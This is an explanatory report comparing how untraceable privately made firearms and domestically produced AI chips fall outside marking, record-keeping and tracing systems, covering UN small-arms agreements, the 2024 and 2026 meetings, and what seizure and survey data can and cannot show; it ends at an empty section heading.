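# Privately made firearms and domestic AI chips that no shared marking scheme covers

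## How marks, records and stock accounts work, and what falls outside them

Police and arms inspectors trace a weapon's origin using the mark its maker put on it and a record that links the mark to a buyer. Privately made firearms, popularly called "ghost guns", are made or assembled outside a licensed factory and usually have no serial number or other maker's mark, and no such record. UN researchers use a broader term, craft production, for all non-industrial weapon making, from village gunsmithing to 3D printing.

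AI accelerators, or AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, present a related problem. Some countries, especially China, now design these chips for their own use and control their manufacture, outside foreign export licensing. The makers may give every chip a serial number, but no foreign or international body has a list of those numbers.

Four terms recur in both cases. Marking means putting a unique identifier on an item, normally at manufacture. Record-keeping means storing, under that identifier, who made the item and who received it. Tracing means following a found item through those records, from its manufacture or import to the point where it left lawful possession. *The International Tracing Instrument* (2018), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats these three as the pillars of small-arms management. The fourth term, reconciliation, means checking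 declared stocks against independent figures for production, imports, exports and destruction.

### One rifle, from serial number to answer

In 1987 and 1988 the Zastava factory in Kragujevac, now in Serbia, made a batch of M70 assault rifles, the Yugoslav version of the AK-47. The factory gave each rifle a serial number, kept a list of the numbers, and recorded which army depot received each rifle. The men who attacked Paris on 13 November 2015 had some of these rifles. French police could tell from the serial number on a rifle that its maker was in another country. According to DW's *Guns linked to Paris attacks made in Serbia* (2015), the police and Interpol asked the Serbian interior ministry to check seven serial numbers, and Zastava looked them up. Within four weeks of the attacks, the factory's director, Milojko Brzakovic, said publicly that Zastava had made every gun and where each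 had gone.

The paper trail for the rifles ends at depots of the Yugoslav army. DW listed rifles that had gone to Croatia, Bosnia, Macedonia and Slovenia, while Sidik's *Guns Used in Paris Attacks Produced In Ex-Yugoslavia`s Arsenal* cites a Reuters report that omits Croatia. Brzakovic told Reuters that anyone could get guns from the army's depots in the 1990s, when Yugoslavia broke up. He called these weapons the hardest to trace, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Weapons linked with Paris attacks produced in Serbia*. One of the seven guns, a semi-automatic M92 pistol, could be traced further. Zastava had exported it to a Florida company in May 2013, so anyone seeking its later history had to inquire in the United States.

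In the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) runs the country's only tracing centre for crime guns. ATF's *Fact Sheet* describes how staff trace a gun in ordinary trade. They identify the maker or importer from the markings, then work through the wholesaler and dealer to the last known retail purchaser. They processed nearly 655,000 requests in fiscal year 2025. Dealers who go out of business must send ATF their sales records within 30 days. Rabinowitz and Perez, in *How the ATF identified the Trump rally shooter in 30 minutes*, describe how analysts used such records after the shooting at Donald Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. The analysts went from the rifle's manufacturer to a closed shop's paper files and found a sale from 2013. The buyer was the gunman's father, which was enough to bring officers to the right house. An ordinary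 trace takes about eight days. A trace ends at the last recorded transfer, so it can't show a later loan, theft or unrecorded private sale.

Two UN agreements set out what states should do so that such requests succeed. Under the United Nations' *Programme of Action to Prevent, Combat and Eradicate the Illicit Trade* (2001), or PoA, states undertake to control small-arms production effectively, ensure that licensed manufacturers mark every weapon, prevent the making and possession of unmarked ones, and keep records for as long as possible. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument or ITI, specifies that the mark should give the maker's name, the country and a serial number, or else a code from which any state can recognise the country of manufacture. The mark should be on a structural part,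 such as the frame or receiver, whose destruction would make the weapon permanently unusable. States should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20, and answer one another's requests promptly. Both agreements are politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow them but have no legal duty to do so. UNODC's *International instruments with global outreach*, teaching material from the UN crime office, contrasts them with the UN Firearms Protocol, a treaty that legally binds the states that join it.

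### Where a trace breaks down

Marks are sometimes removed. Conflict Armament Research's *Islamic State Weapons in Kobane* (2015) describes two Chinese CQ rifles that investigators examined after Kurdish fighters captured them in northern Syria. Someone had milled off the markings and serial numbers and painted the bare metal black. The investigators could still identify the model. They also recognised the method, because they and the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, had seen hundreds of CQ rifles in South Sudan in 2013 with the numbers removed and painted over in the same way. That is a useful lead about a supply route, but without a serial number nobody could ask the manufacturer about either rifle.

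More often the mark is there, but an official records it incorrectly. *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, a 2026 UNIDIR primer by Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of international trace requests identify the weapon incompletely or incorrectly. The figure comes from an expert interview, not a count of requests, so it is better read as informed opinion. The mistakes are simple ones, such as reading the letter I as the numeral 1 or copying down some other number stamped on the gun.

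Records can also be gone by the time a weapon is traced. *Tracking the illicit traffic in weapons* (Lewis 2016) describes a typical case for customs officers, in which a rifle that a foreign government received in the mid-1970s turns up at a border forty years later, long after the sale papers have gone. Forty years is longer than either retention period in the ITI, so every state involved could meet the agreed minimum and still have no records to consult. Zastava could answer in 2015 because it had kept the serial numbers of everything it ever produced, through a war and the breakup of Yugoslavia.

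A state that holds a record may also decline to share it. Under the ITI, a government may delay, restrict or refuse an answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, though it should give its reasons. Refusal is common enough that Nicolin and colleagues name unwillingness to trace and respond as one of the two key barriers to international tracing, along with misidentification. In one case, Conflict Armament Research traced weapons found with Islamic State to suppliers in the European Union. Those suppliers' governments named the US Army as the purchaser, but the trace went no further. The organisation's investigator, Damien Spleeters, told The Defense Post that US internal policy was not to respond to trace requests for weapons.

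A privately made firearm never enters the system of marks and records. Nicolin and colleagues show a pistol that police recovered at the scene of a homicide. Its maker had combined unmarked, unregulated parts for a SIG Sauer P250 with a home-made fire control unit, and the finished gun carried no marking. Other craft producers copy the markings of a commercial model, which may be worse for the investigator, who then sends a plausible request about the wrong gun. The ITI formally covers such weapons, because it classes as illicit any small arm that lacks the proper marking or was made without a licence, but its tracing procedure has no genuine marking to start from. Nicolin and colleagues point out that the states that adopted the PoA in 2001 assumed that government-licensed industrial companies would make complete weapons.

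### The parts of an AI accelerator

The receiver or frame usually determines what counts as one firearm, but an AI accelerator could be counted as a unit at several stages of production. Production begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a chip factory prints a few dozen copies of a large circuit. The factory cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies, some of which don't work. A packaging plant then joins one or more good dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keep data close to the processor and usually come from a different manufacturer. The resulting package is what people mean by an accelerator or an AI chip. Server makers mount the packages on boards, commonly eight to a server.

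The total depends on which unit is counted. Nvidia's H100 has one large processor die and its later B200 has two, so the number of dies differs from the number of accelerators. The package is the closest equivalent to a firearm's receiver, since each accelerator has exactly one. Counting dies and HBM stacks is still a useful check, because the supply of each limits how many accelerators can be finished. Packages also differ greatly in computing power, so to add different models together, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same amount.

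### Stock accounts

Tracing starts from a found item. Reconciliation starts from totals, and it can begin before anyone has found anything. The basic account has five terms on one side:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − destruction = expected closing stock

The holder separately declares what it has at the end of the period. The residual is the difference between the expected and declared figures.

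If a police force starts the year with 1,000 rifles, buys 200 and destroys 50, it should end with 1,150. In an armoury's account, purchases take the place of production and imports. If the force reports 1,138, the residual is 12. Twelve rifles may have been stolen, or a clerk may have failed to record 12 that were destroyed. The residual is the same in either case, and it does not show which rifles are missing. To find that out, the force needs a list of serial numbers to check against the rifles in the racks. Marks are therefore useful in a stock account, although the account works without them as long as someone can count the rifles.

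A stock account does not work without independent figures. If the body that declares the stock also supplies the production figure, it can leave a whole workshop out of both, and the residual will still be zero. An outsider can catch the omission only by estimating production another way, for instance from the materials and machines used. This is close to hopeless for craft-made guns, because the same printers, pipes and metal bars go to many lawful buyers. A modern chip factory is far larger and more conspicuous, and it depends on specialised equipment, so an outsider has something to measure.

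Even then, the residual is no more reliable than the least certain term. If an outside estimate of production could be 100,000 chips too high or too low, a residual of 50,000 is no evidence that anyone has hidden chips.

### Three conditions that "unmarked" runs together

Writers on guns and writers on chips both use "unmarked" or "untraceable" for situations that have little in common.

An item may have no identifier, like the pistol from the homicide scene or the rifles from Kobane after the milling. No one can start a trace from its number, but it can still be counted once someone has it in hand. The obvious remedy is to mark it, and under the ITI states commit to marking and recording the illicit weapons they find, or destroying them.

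An item may instead have a good identifier but a record that the inquirer cannot see. The weapons from the US Army purchase had lot numbers, and European suppliers could say who had bought them, but the purchaser did not provide an answer. Foreign inquirers face the same problem with domestic AI chips that carry a maker's serial number. Adding more marks would not help in such cases, because the inquirer would still lack access to the record.

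An item can also fall outside the system because nobody has declared that it exists. A crate of rifles in a depot may have intact factory numbers but appear on no inventory, and a data centre may hold properly numbered accelerators that its government has left out of every return. Marking rules and promises to answer trace requests do not reveal such items, because no one knows to ask about them. Someone has to come across them or notice that the totals do not add up.

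The conditions can overlap. A pistol that its maker printed and put in a drawer has no identifier and no declaration. If the maker engraves a number on it but tells nobody, the gun has an identifier but is as hidden as before.

No international marking regime exists for AI chips. No treaty or UN agreement obliges a maker to number its accelerators, keep records of them for a set period, or answer another government's questions about them. Calling a chip "outside the regime" can therefore only mean that it falls outside some country's export controls or a proposed scheme. A chip that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory makes for use in China breaks no international marking rule, whereas a rifle made without a licence is illicit under the ITI from the day it is assembled. The chip's absence from foreign records is not in itself a sign of concealment.

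## What UN small-arms meetings have said about home-made and 3D-printed weapons

In section II, paragraph 2 of the PoA, states undertake to exercise "effective control over the production" of small arms within their jurisdiction. This undertaking covers someone who prints a pistol in a spare room as well as a factory, because both make small arms on a state's territory.

The PoA covers home gunmaking only by implication. Its drafters had licensed companies in mind, and its rules on licensing, marking and record-keeping all depend on makers identifying themselves to the authorities. Home makers have not applied for a licence, so officials have none to refuse or withdraw. The PoA applies to them only through states' promise to make illegal manufacture a crime. Nicolin and colleagues find that most national law also regulates industrial production and deals with unlicensed craft makers by implication.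 In many countries, it punishes these makers after they have made a gun but does little to prevent them from making one.

The word "illicit", used throughout the UN texts on the subject, creates a further difficulty. Nicolin and colleagues apply it to manufacture that breaks an international commitment, and reserve "illegal" for manufacture that breaks national law. A village gunsmith in a country without adequate gun laws may therefore be making illicit weapons without doing anything illegal. States also have not agreed on a definition of craft production.

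### From village workshops to printers

By 2008, Cameroon and Ghana had pointed to the need to better understand local illicit manufacture. Nicolin and colleagues take this from a UNIDIR analysis of the national reports that states had submitted since 2002. The earliest printed gun in their timeline, the Liberator, appeared in 2013. It was a single-shot pistol with fifteen printed parts and a common nail for a firing pin.

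Government experts discussed 3D printing under the PoA in June 2015, and the chair's summary recorded concern about it. The summary gives the chair's understanding of the discussion, and governments do not negotiate such summaries line by line. Ideas that delegates were still discussing in 2026 were already circulating in 2015. Nicolin and colleagues cite the summary when they describe laws against possessing or distributing digital blueprints for weapons, and when they recommend outreach to businesses and institutions whose tools a home maker might use.

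The 2018 review conference covered the conversion of replica and blank-firing guns into live ones and the reactivation of deactivated weapons. Both produce a working gun outside a licensed factory, although a factory made most of its parts. The conference also covered weapons with polymer frames, because criminals can remove a number from plastic far more easily than from metal. Belgium had sent the preparatory committee a working paper on marking and tracing these weapons.

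In the *BMS7 Final Outcome Document* (2021), from the United Nations' seventh biennial meeting, states expressed "grave concern" about the illicit trade and listed illicit manufacture first, before brokering, transfer and circulation. They adopted almost the same sentence three years later. Diplomats reuse agreed wording to avoid negotiating it again, so their additions are more informative than the text they repeat.

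### What states agreed in 2024

The fourth review conference, held in New York from 18 to 28 June 2024, adopted its outcome document by consensus (United Nations, 2024, annex). In paragraph 85, states undertake to combat illicit manufacture, which "may include" weapons that are "illicitly craft manufactured, illicitly converted, illicitly privately manufactured" or made "through the illicit use of additive manufacture technologies, such as 3D printing".

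The full list appears in four other paragraphs, so the negotiators evidently regarded it as settled wording. It is also heavily qualified, with paragraph 85 using "illicit" or "illicitly" five times and referring twice to national law. A government that licenses village gunsmiths therefore need not count them as illicit producers, and one that has no law on printed guns could argue that the list does not yet oblige it to do anything.

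In other paragraphs, states agreed to take steps against illicit manufacture enabled by sharing blueprints and construction data, on paper or electronically. They agreed to talk to the 3D-printing industry about misuse, without hindering lawful use of the technology. They also agreed to carry out the ITI's commitments on marking, record-keeping and tracing "regardless of the materials or manufacturing methods used". That wording makes it hard for a government to argue that printed guns are exempt because the ITI's drafters had steel guns in mind. In practice, though, someone who is hiding a gun from the police is still unlikely to stamp a number on it.

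In paragraph 91, states promised to consider the difficulties of marking and tracing polymer and modular weapons. A modular weapon has interchangeable parts, so after a few swaps one gun may carry several serial numbers. These problems mostly concern factory products, but they overlap with home production. Nicolin and colleagues warn that criminals can combine unmarked parts from different manufacturers or countries into a working gun with no mark.

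The same researchers conclude that PoA outcome documents have not yet given states recommendations on how to deal with 3D printing. This slightly understates the 2024 text, which has paragraphs on blueprints and on talks with the industry, but it is right in substance. States agreed on what they wanted to prevent but did not describe a law, police procedure or detection method that would prevent it.

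States asked the new technical expert group to develop recommendations by consensus on new designs and methods, "in particular polymer and modular weapons, and firearms produced using 3D printing", with a focus on international cooperation and assistance (paragraph 174). The group meets in the same weeks as the biennial meetings of 2026 and 2028. States are to consider adopting its recommendations in 2028, or at the 2030 review conference at the latest. The challenges the group must examine, listed in paragraph 175, include the "illicit 3D printing" of small arms, their parts and their accessories, but not craft and private manufacture, which states had named in paragraph 85.

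### The expert group's first session

According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the ninth biennial meeting ran from 1 to 5 June 2026, and the expert group met on the last two days. Michael Imran Kanu, Sierra Leone's ambassador to the UN, chaired the group and read out his summary at the closing session. The United Nations (2026) has published an unofficial transcript of that session, produced by speech-recognition software. Kanu stressed that the summary was his own responsibility and did not imply that states had agreed to it. He attributed most of its points to "some states" without naming or counting them, so the summary doesn't show how many governments supported each of those points.

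The first challenge delegates discussed was that the ITI does not define modular, polymer or 3D-printed weapons or their parts. Some states suggested requiring every manufacturer of a modular weapon to name one main component, and only that component's serial number would create an entry in the national database. Delegates disagreed about the value of also marking other components.

Kanu recorded some states' concern that printed parts and conversion devices, which can make a semi-automatic weapon fully automatic, were spreading and becoming more sophisticated. Delegates also discussed how reliable printed weapons are. Some governments had changed their laws to criminalise illicit manufacture by printing, and some had made it an offence to distribute, download or possess the design files. Proposals included software that stops a printer from making firearms, revised procedures for seizing,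 examining and tracing printed guns, and more training for police and customs officers. Delegates also wanted to approach courier services, printing companies and social media platforms, which could report suspicious activity and remove files.

Most of these measures target files, machines and parcels because there is no licensed manufacturer to regulate. Nicolin and colleagues consider the files and instructions a more promising target than the machines. Printers and milling machines have so many lawful uses that restricting their sale would do disproportionate harm. The know-how spreads mainly through open platforms such as X and Reddit, and much less through the dark web, so officials can watch it more easily. However, removing a file from one site does not remove the copies people have already saved.

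Some delegations urged the group to protect licensed activities and not to draw resources away from ordinary diversion, meaning the leakage of guns from lawful to unlawful hands. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, had made a similar point more bluntly at the 2024 conference. "Terrorists and criminals do not manufacture these arms," he said, as quoted in Daily Times' *UN chief lauds ‘strong’ new recommendations to limit proliferation of small arms*. He said they buy them on illicit markets or receive them from outsiders who want to destabilise a country. Akram was talking about modern, sophisticated weapons in the hands of groups such as the Pakistani Taliban, so his remark is a poor guide to countries where criminals do make guns. Only seizure records can show how common that is.

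Kanu's summary leaves nearly all of the group's work for 2028. Before then, he wants states to agree on technical terms and consult further on marking modular and polymer frames and on recovering erased numbers. He did not list printing or craft production as subjects for those consultations, but he promised to strengthen contacts with the 3D-printing industry. Some states asked for at least one in-person meeting before 2028, while others preferred online sessions, which specialists could join from their capitals. Kanu observed that manufacturing methods are changing faster than the group's timetable allows. Nicolin and colleagues suggest that states consider keeping the group, or creating a successor, after 2028.

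### How the 2026 outcome passed

The biennial meeting adopted its outcome document on 5 June by 128 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, according to the United Nations transcript. Nicholas Mele, who observed the meeting as a volunteer for a Catholic peace organisation, had written in Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* that disagreements seemed unresolved. He reported that Iran and the United States had both objected to "gendered language" and that Iran had also objected to passages on maritime issues.

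The transcript supports only part of his explanation. The United States asked for separate votes on three paragraphs. It thought one asked too little of states that receive aid, another might support hiring on grounds other than merit, and the last might imply a duty to transfer technology. Iran asked for separate votes on two paragraphs mentioning maritime matters because it believed they widened the scope of the PoA. It also wanted the text to reaffirm that the measures were voluntary and to address "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions. In the recorded session, the United States and Libya objected to references to gender, but Iran did not.

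Belgium, South Africa, Ghana, Colombia and Nigeria opposed separate votes. The meeting's chair, James Larsen of Australia, treated the American and Iranian requests as a motion to divide the text, on which the rules required a vote. The motion failed by 94 votes to 3, with 24 abstentions. Iran then requested a vote on the whole document. The transcript gives the totals for that vote but does not name the one state that voted against or the one that abstained.

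No speaker in that debate cited 3D-printed or home-made weapons as a reason for objecting, but the dispute still has some bearing on them. The expert group's mandate focuses on cooperation and assistance, and the United States dissociated itself from several paragraphs on technology transfer and capacity-building. If the group recommends scanners or digital registries in 2028, poorer states will ask who will provide them. The loss of consensus may matter more, because the expert group can make a recommendation only if no member objects, whereas states at a biennial meeting can outvote a dissenting government.

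### Printing alone, or every kind of craft production

The mandate's wording treats printing as a subject of its own. Nicolin and colleagues argue that printing is one of several craft techniques, all of which pose the same problems for governments. Many designs combine printed parts with metal parts that the maker has milled, and a maker can also fit a milled part to factory-made ones. The fire control unit of the unmarked pistol from the homicide scene was made on a computer-controlled milling machine, so a group that considered only printers would miss the part that made the pistol home-made. France had submitted a working paper to the 2024 conference that covered the craft manufacturing of small arms as a whole, and Nicolin and colleagues cite it to support putting printing in that wider category.

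The narrower wording has a practical advantage in a body that works by consensus. Gunsmithing is an old trade and lawful in some countries, whereas printed guns are new everywhere and have fewer defenders. Governments that could never agree on the status of village gunsmiths may still agree on a rule about design files. But such a rule would be easy to evade if makers could go back to pipes and a milling machine, so Nicolin and colleagues have the better argument on the merits. The mandate may also leave some room for their broader approach, because the words "in particular" come before polymer, modular and printed weapons in paragraph 174, and a chair could reasonably read the three as examples.

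The 2024 text leaves open whether a government should ban craft makers or license them. States agreed to make manufacture without a licence a criminal offence, subject to their national law, but this does not stop them from licensing artisans. The choice greatly affects tracing. A government can require a licensed gunsmith to stamp numbers on guns and keep a ledger, and can inspect the workshop. If it bans the trade, it can prosecute the gunsmith but will have no record of the guns the workshop goes on making. But licensing requires officials to find and supervise many small workshops, and a licensed gunsmith may still sell some guns off the books.

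The measures Kanu listed for printed weapons are meant to prevent, detect or punish home production, and none would license home makers. This approach may suit a hobbyist with a printer better than a village with an established gunmaking trade. UN meetings have produced little evidence on whether such measures or licensing leads to more marked guns. The experience of countries that have passed marking laws is a better source.

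### The firearms industry's complaint

Gun makers and owners' groups have a different objection, about who advises the diplomats. In Shooting News Weekly's *‘We Have Lawyers’*, a writer who speaks for the US National Rifle Association (NRA) complains that the expert group excluded the NRA, which attended as an industry representative. The writer says the NRA's delegate had to listen in silence to academics, although few others in the room had practical knowledge of designing and making firearms. The writer also reports that an early draft of the outcome document called for an industry code of conduct, which the NRA fears would make manufacturers, shippers and banks liable for other people's gun crimes.

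Kanu did not answer the complaint directly. Under the 2024 mandate, the chair "may invite" specialists from industry, academia and civil society to give briefings, so no organisation has a right to speak. Kanu's summary mentions informal consultations with industry before the session and promises more contact with arms manufacturers. The NRA's writer acknowledges that Kanu met the association outside the formal proceedings. Industry groups have also spoken at other PoA meetings, including the 2024 conference, where an Italian association of sporting and civilian arms makers and an import-export group both made statements, according to the United Nations report.

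A private meeting with the chair is still a weaker form of participation than briefing the delegates. The objection is strong for polymer and modular weapons, because manufacturers decide where a serial number goes and know how hard it is to remove. Nicolin and colleagues, who work for a UN institute, also describe the views of industry and law enforcement as particularly important. Licensed gun makers can contribute less on home production, which the companies that make printers or host design files have more control over.

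The article is less reliable on the final vote. It reports that the chair used UN lawyers to prevent votes on the disputed paragraphs and that the meeting adopted the document to applause. It omits that delegates first voted 94 to 3 against dividing the text, and that 128 states then voted for the whole document. The American delegate argued on procedural grounds that the United States had made three separate proposals, each of which deserved its own vote, and that earlier meetings had allowed votes on individual paragraphs.

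### What a government commits itself to

The 2024 outcome text treats illicit private manufacture and illicit 3D printing as matters for the PoA and the ITI. States that disagree about gun ownership, sanctions and foreign aid all allowed its adoption, which is good evidence of what governments accept. Any of them would now find it difficult to claim that home-made weapons fall outside the two agreements.

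The text is much weaker evidence of what governments do. The PoA and the ITI are politically binding only, and many of the 2024 undertakings apply "as appropriate" and in line with national law. A government can join the consensus without having a law on printed guns or police who can recognise them. National reports are not strong evidence either. They are voluntary, although states promised in the 2024 outcome to make "all reasonable efforts" to submit them every two years. The conference also asked the UN secretariat to analyse progress for the 2026 meeting, but that analysis was to be based on information from the same governments.

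States also did not ask one another how many guns people make outside licensed factories. The closest request in the United Nations text is for comparable national data on weapons that authorities have seized or recovered. A government that fully complied would know about the home-made guns its police had found but would still have to guess how many others existed.

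## What seizures, surveys and forensic studies show about unmarked firearms

Estimates of how many guns people make outside licensed factories are rare. Researchers usually survey governments, count the guns police recover, or collect reports of individual cases. Forensic examiners instead try to find out where a single gun came from when it has no serial number.

### Asking governments

UNIDIR sent a questionnaire on craft production to all UN member states between July 2023 and March 2024. Eighty states replied, and 58 of them said people were using or producing craft-made small arms in their country (Vecchioni 2024, *Unregulated Production*). That is nearly three quarters of the respondents but only 30 per cent of the UN's 193 members. Governments that had never come across such guns may have had little reason to reply, so the true share of affected states could be well below three quarters.

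The questionnaire recorded which types of weapon were present in each state, not how many. Respondents could report several types, and 44 states reported craft-made handguns, 38 shotguns and 15 sub-machine guns or machine guns. A country whose police had once found a converted pistol would count as one affected state, and so would Ghana, where gunsmiths make about 200,000 illegal weapons a year, according to an estimate Vecchioni quotes. The questions also treated 2013 to 2024 as a single period, so the replies are a poor basis for judging whether the problem has grown.

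The survey replies are more useful for showing which techniques people use in each region. States in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean most often reported guns that craft producers had made from scratch. European and other Western states more often reported conversions of blank-firing weapons. Reports of 3D printing came mainly from Western states, Latin America and the Caribbean, and no African respondent had encountered it. African states sent 39 per cent of the replies but make up only 28 per cent of the UN's membership, so Vecchioni adjusted the regional comparisons for the uneven response.

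The officials who replied often had little information. Vecchioni found that even governments with rules on craft production had little centralised data on it, and that several agencies often kept separate records. A "no" on the form may therefore mean that nobody had checked.

### What police and laboratories have recovered

The best-known seizure figures are from the United States. *The growing and multifaceted global threat of privately made and other non-industrial* (2024), a working paper by Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR for that year's UN review conference, puts the number of privately made firearms seized there at 1,758 in 2016 and 19,344 in 2021, an elevenfold rise. Many of the guns appear to come from kits or partly finished frames and receivers, which buyers complete at home.

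*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) cites ATF's total for the same six years, about 45,240 reports of suspected privately made firearms that police had recovered, including in 692 investigations of homicide or attempted homicide. If the 2021 figure comes from the same ATF series, that year accounts for more than two fifths of the total. The series therefore ends while the yearly count was still rising steeply, so it can't be used to estimate the level in 2026.

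Most guns that American police recover still come from factories. In 2021, ATF traced 361,587 firearms recovered within the United States, according to *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, 2025), a paper from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. There was about one reported privately made gun for every nineteen guns traced, but this ratio gives only a rough idea of scale because the reports and the traces are different kinds of record.

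Quebec's provincial forensic laboratory told the Small Arms Survey that as many as 14 per cent of the seized firearms it examined in 2023 were 3D-printed. The share had been 1 per cent a year from 2016 to 2022. These figures cover only guns that reached the laboratory, and police may be more likely to send in an unfamiliar printed gun than an ordinary hunting rifle. Without the number of guns examined, it is also impossible to tell whether one or two large seizures caused the increase.

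Dutch police estimate that about 40 per cent of the 5,000 firearms they seize each year, or some 2,000 guns, are converted or modified. The working paper takes this estimate from *Privately Made Firearms in the European Union*, by Schroeder, Florquin and colleagues. They argue that criminals increasingly see privately made guns as workable substitutes for factory ones. The round numbers suggest that the estimate is an informed approximation rather than a count.

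The American, Canadian and Dutch figures can't be added together or ranked, because each covers a different group of weapons. The American series covers privately made firearms in general, including frames or receivers on their own and pistols that owners assembled from unmarked metal kits. The Quebec percentage covers printed guns only. The Dutch figure includes factory-made alarm pistols later converted to fire live rounds.

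### Why seizures do not measure production

The number of home-made guns in police records depends on two unknowns:

guns recorded = guns in circulation × share that police find and recognise

Seizure figures alone do not show how much the number of home-made guns in circulation grew, because the share that American police find and recognise may have changed. Suppose, for illustration, that police found and recognised 1 in 100 of these guns in 2016 and 1 in 20 in 2021. There would then have been about 176,000 in circulation in 2016 and 387,000 in 2021, so the stock would have roughly doubled while the recorded number rose elevenfold. If the share had stayed the same, the stock would also have risen elevenfold.

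Much of what changes the share is unrelated to gunmaking. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues point to police budgets, shifts in operational priorities and agencies' willingness to report seizures. Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, first seized unmarked guns with home-finished frames in September 2022, during an Interpol-coordinated operation across the Caribbean, but such guns may have reached the islands earlier unnoticed. Vecchioni similarly suggests that the European countries reporting the most seizures, among them the Netherlands, France, Spain and Germany, may be the most attentive rather than the worst affected. High reporting tends to go with a strong focus on counter-terrorism.

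A change in how officers classify guns can have the same effect. If a police force starts recording unnumbered pistols as privately made instead of "manufacturer unknown", its count of privately made guns rises without any additional gun. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The UN crime office collected firearm seizure figures for 2016 and 2017 from 81 countries. Totals ranged from fewer than 10 guns to more than 300,000, and some countries left seizures out for administrative reasons. Police also seize guns over paperwork, such as a lapsed licence, so a total may include guns that nobody made or moved illegally.

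Guns also last for decades, so a pistol that police found in 2021 could have been made years earlier. ATF can calculate the time between a factory gun's retail sale and its recovery at a crime scene, but a home-made gun has no recorded sale. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a rise in seizures comes from new production and how much from police finding older guns.

Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues think seizures are a better guide to the illicit gun market than to the drug market, because most lawfully made guns can be traced to their source by serial number. Researchers have also estimated a country's illicit stock from the proportion of seized guns that are illicit and the number of legal guns there. But privately made guns usually have no serial number, and there is no register of lawful ones on which to base such an estimate.

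Better policing is unlikely to explain the whole American increase in seizures. If the number of home-made guns had stayed constant, the rate at which police found and recognised them must have risen elevenfold between 2016 and 2021, which is possible but would be remarkable. More likely, both the number of guns and the attention police paid to them grew, though the seizure figures don't measure how much each contributed.

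Investigators can occasionally estimate production directly. In 2022, after more than eight months of work, Interpol and police from Ecuador and the United States broke up a group producing rifles in Ecuador. They estimated that it made an average of five a week, or about 260 a year. Police can't infer from this one workshop how many others they missed.

### Collecting cases of 3D-printed guns

Between February 2021 and August 2023, Schaufelbühl and colleagues searched news sites, police announcements, blogs and social media, mainly in English, German, Spanish and French, for incidents involving 3D-printed firearms or parts. They added a few cases from forensic and firearms experts and removed duplicates, which left 186 cases from 2014 to August 2023.

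Police seizures made up 164 of the cases. In eight others, someone fired a printed gun or a gun with printed parts, and the rest included offers for sale and official buybacks. The yearly number stayed in single digits until 2020 and then rose sharply. North America had 110 cases, Europe 45, Oceania 17, Asia 10 and South America 4. Africa had none, which matches the replies to UNIDIR's questionnaire.

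A single case can involve several guns. About a third of the seizures involved one printed firearm and another third involved at least two, while fewer than ten cases involved more than ten firearms. In almost 30 cases, the reports didn't make the number clear. The collection also covers only a small fraction of what police recover. It has 70 American cases over nearly a decade, whereas ATF received more than 19,000 reports of privately made guns in 2021 alone. Printed guns are only part of that larger number, and no one can work out their share from 70 published cases.

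Publicity strongly influences the pattern. Half of the North American cases came from official sources, compared with about a third of the European ones, and American court records are unusually easy to consult. Schaufelbühl and colleagues warn that the results may not show the true extent of the problem or how it is distributed between countries. They attribute the increase since 2021 partly to more police announcements and media interest, and partly to better designs and a growing online community. Their own search began in February 2021, which may also have contributed, since older local news stories are harder to find.

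The increase came later in the Quebec laboratory's figures. Printed guns remained at 1 per cent of its examinations through 2022, although the number of North American cases more than doubled in both 2021 and 2022. Quebec may differ from the rest of North America, and printed guns can remain a constant share of guns examined while published incidents rise. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that printed guns increased sharply everywhere in 2021.

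Press reports can also be wrong. Several outlets reported that the attacker in Halle, Germany, had used partly printed guns in the 2019 attack, and later had to correct the story. A user of X claimed to have earned $21,000 in gift cards at a buyback by handing in printed guns and parts that had cost about $50 in materials, and the organisers then changed the rules. If the claim is true, the buyback distorted the evidence by prompting people to make some of the items it collected.

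The eight shootings and accidental discharges are weak evidence about how often criminals use printed guns. Schaufelbühl and colleagues suggest either that people have rarely fired them or that police have kept such incidents out of the news. Nicolin and colleagues, citing this study and a 2025 article by Rueben Dass, report documented uses of printed guns in crime and, more rarely, in armed conflict. Neither statement gives a rate of use, because nobody knows how many printed guns exist.

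### Factory parts in home-made guns

Schaufelbühl and colleagues found almost fully printed guns in only 14 of these cases. In 87 they found a printed frame or receiver with mostly conventional gun parts, and in 64 they found hybrids, which combine printed parts with ordinary hardware that the law does not treat as gun components. These figures overlap because some cases involved more than one type.

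Investigators can start from the bought parts, but how useful these are depends on national law. In the United States, the frame or receiver is the only part that manufacturers must number, so someone who makes that part at home can buy all the others without leaving a serial number for police to trace. Swiss and German law also requires numbers on parts such as the barrel, so a home-made gun with a factory barrel may still carry one. In Europe and Oceania, however, most of the reported guns were hybrids. Stricter control of components seems to have pushed makers towards hardware that has no gun number.

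A number on a part is useful only if somebody has recorded it. Nicolin and colleagues explain that many states record only a gun's main serial number, and that recording every numbered part would give their registries more work. Small parts may have room for only a portion of the number. Interpol's tracing database now lets police search for numbered components, and the researchers recommend tracing every numbered part when the numbers on a gun do not match. A successful trace would lead to the last recorded owner of the barrel or slide, who may know nothing about the finished weapon.

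Police can also trace unnumbered parts to a supplier. The group in Ecuador bought components from gun shops in Miami. Brazilian police, who have seized growing numbers of home-assembled rifles, follow shipments of parts from the United States and across the border from Paraguay. In a contribution to Vecchioni's report, they say this work and cooperation with American agencies have helped break up criminal groups. Such investigations reveal a supply route, which is often more useful than the history of one gun. They don't work for guns that village gunsmiths make from local materials.

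### Connecting guns that have no number

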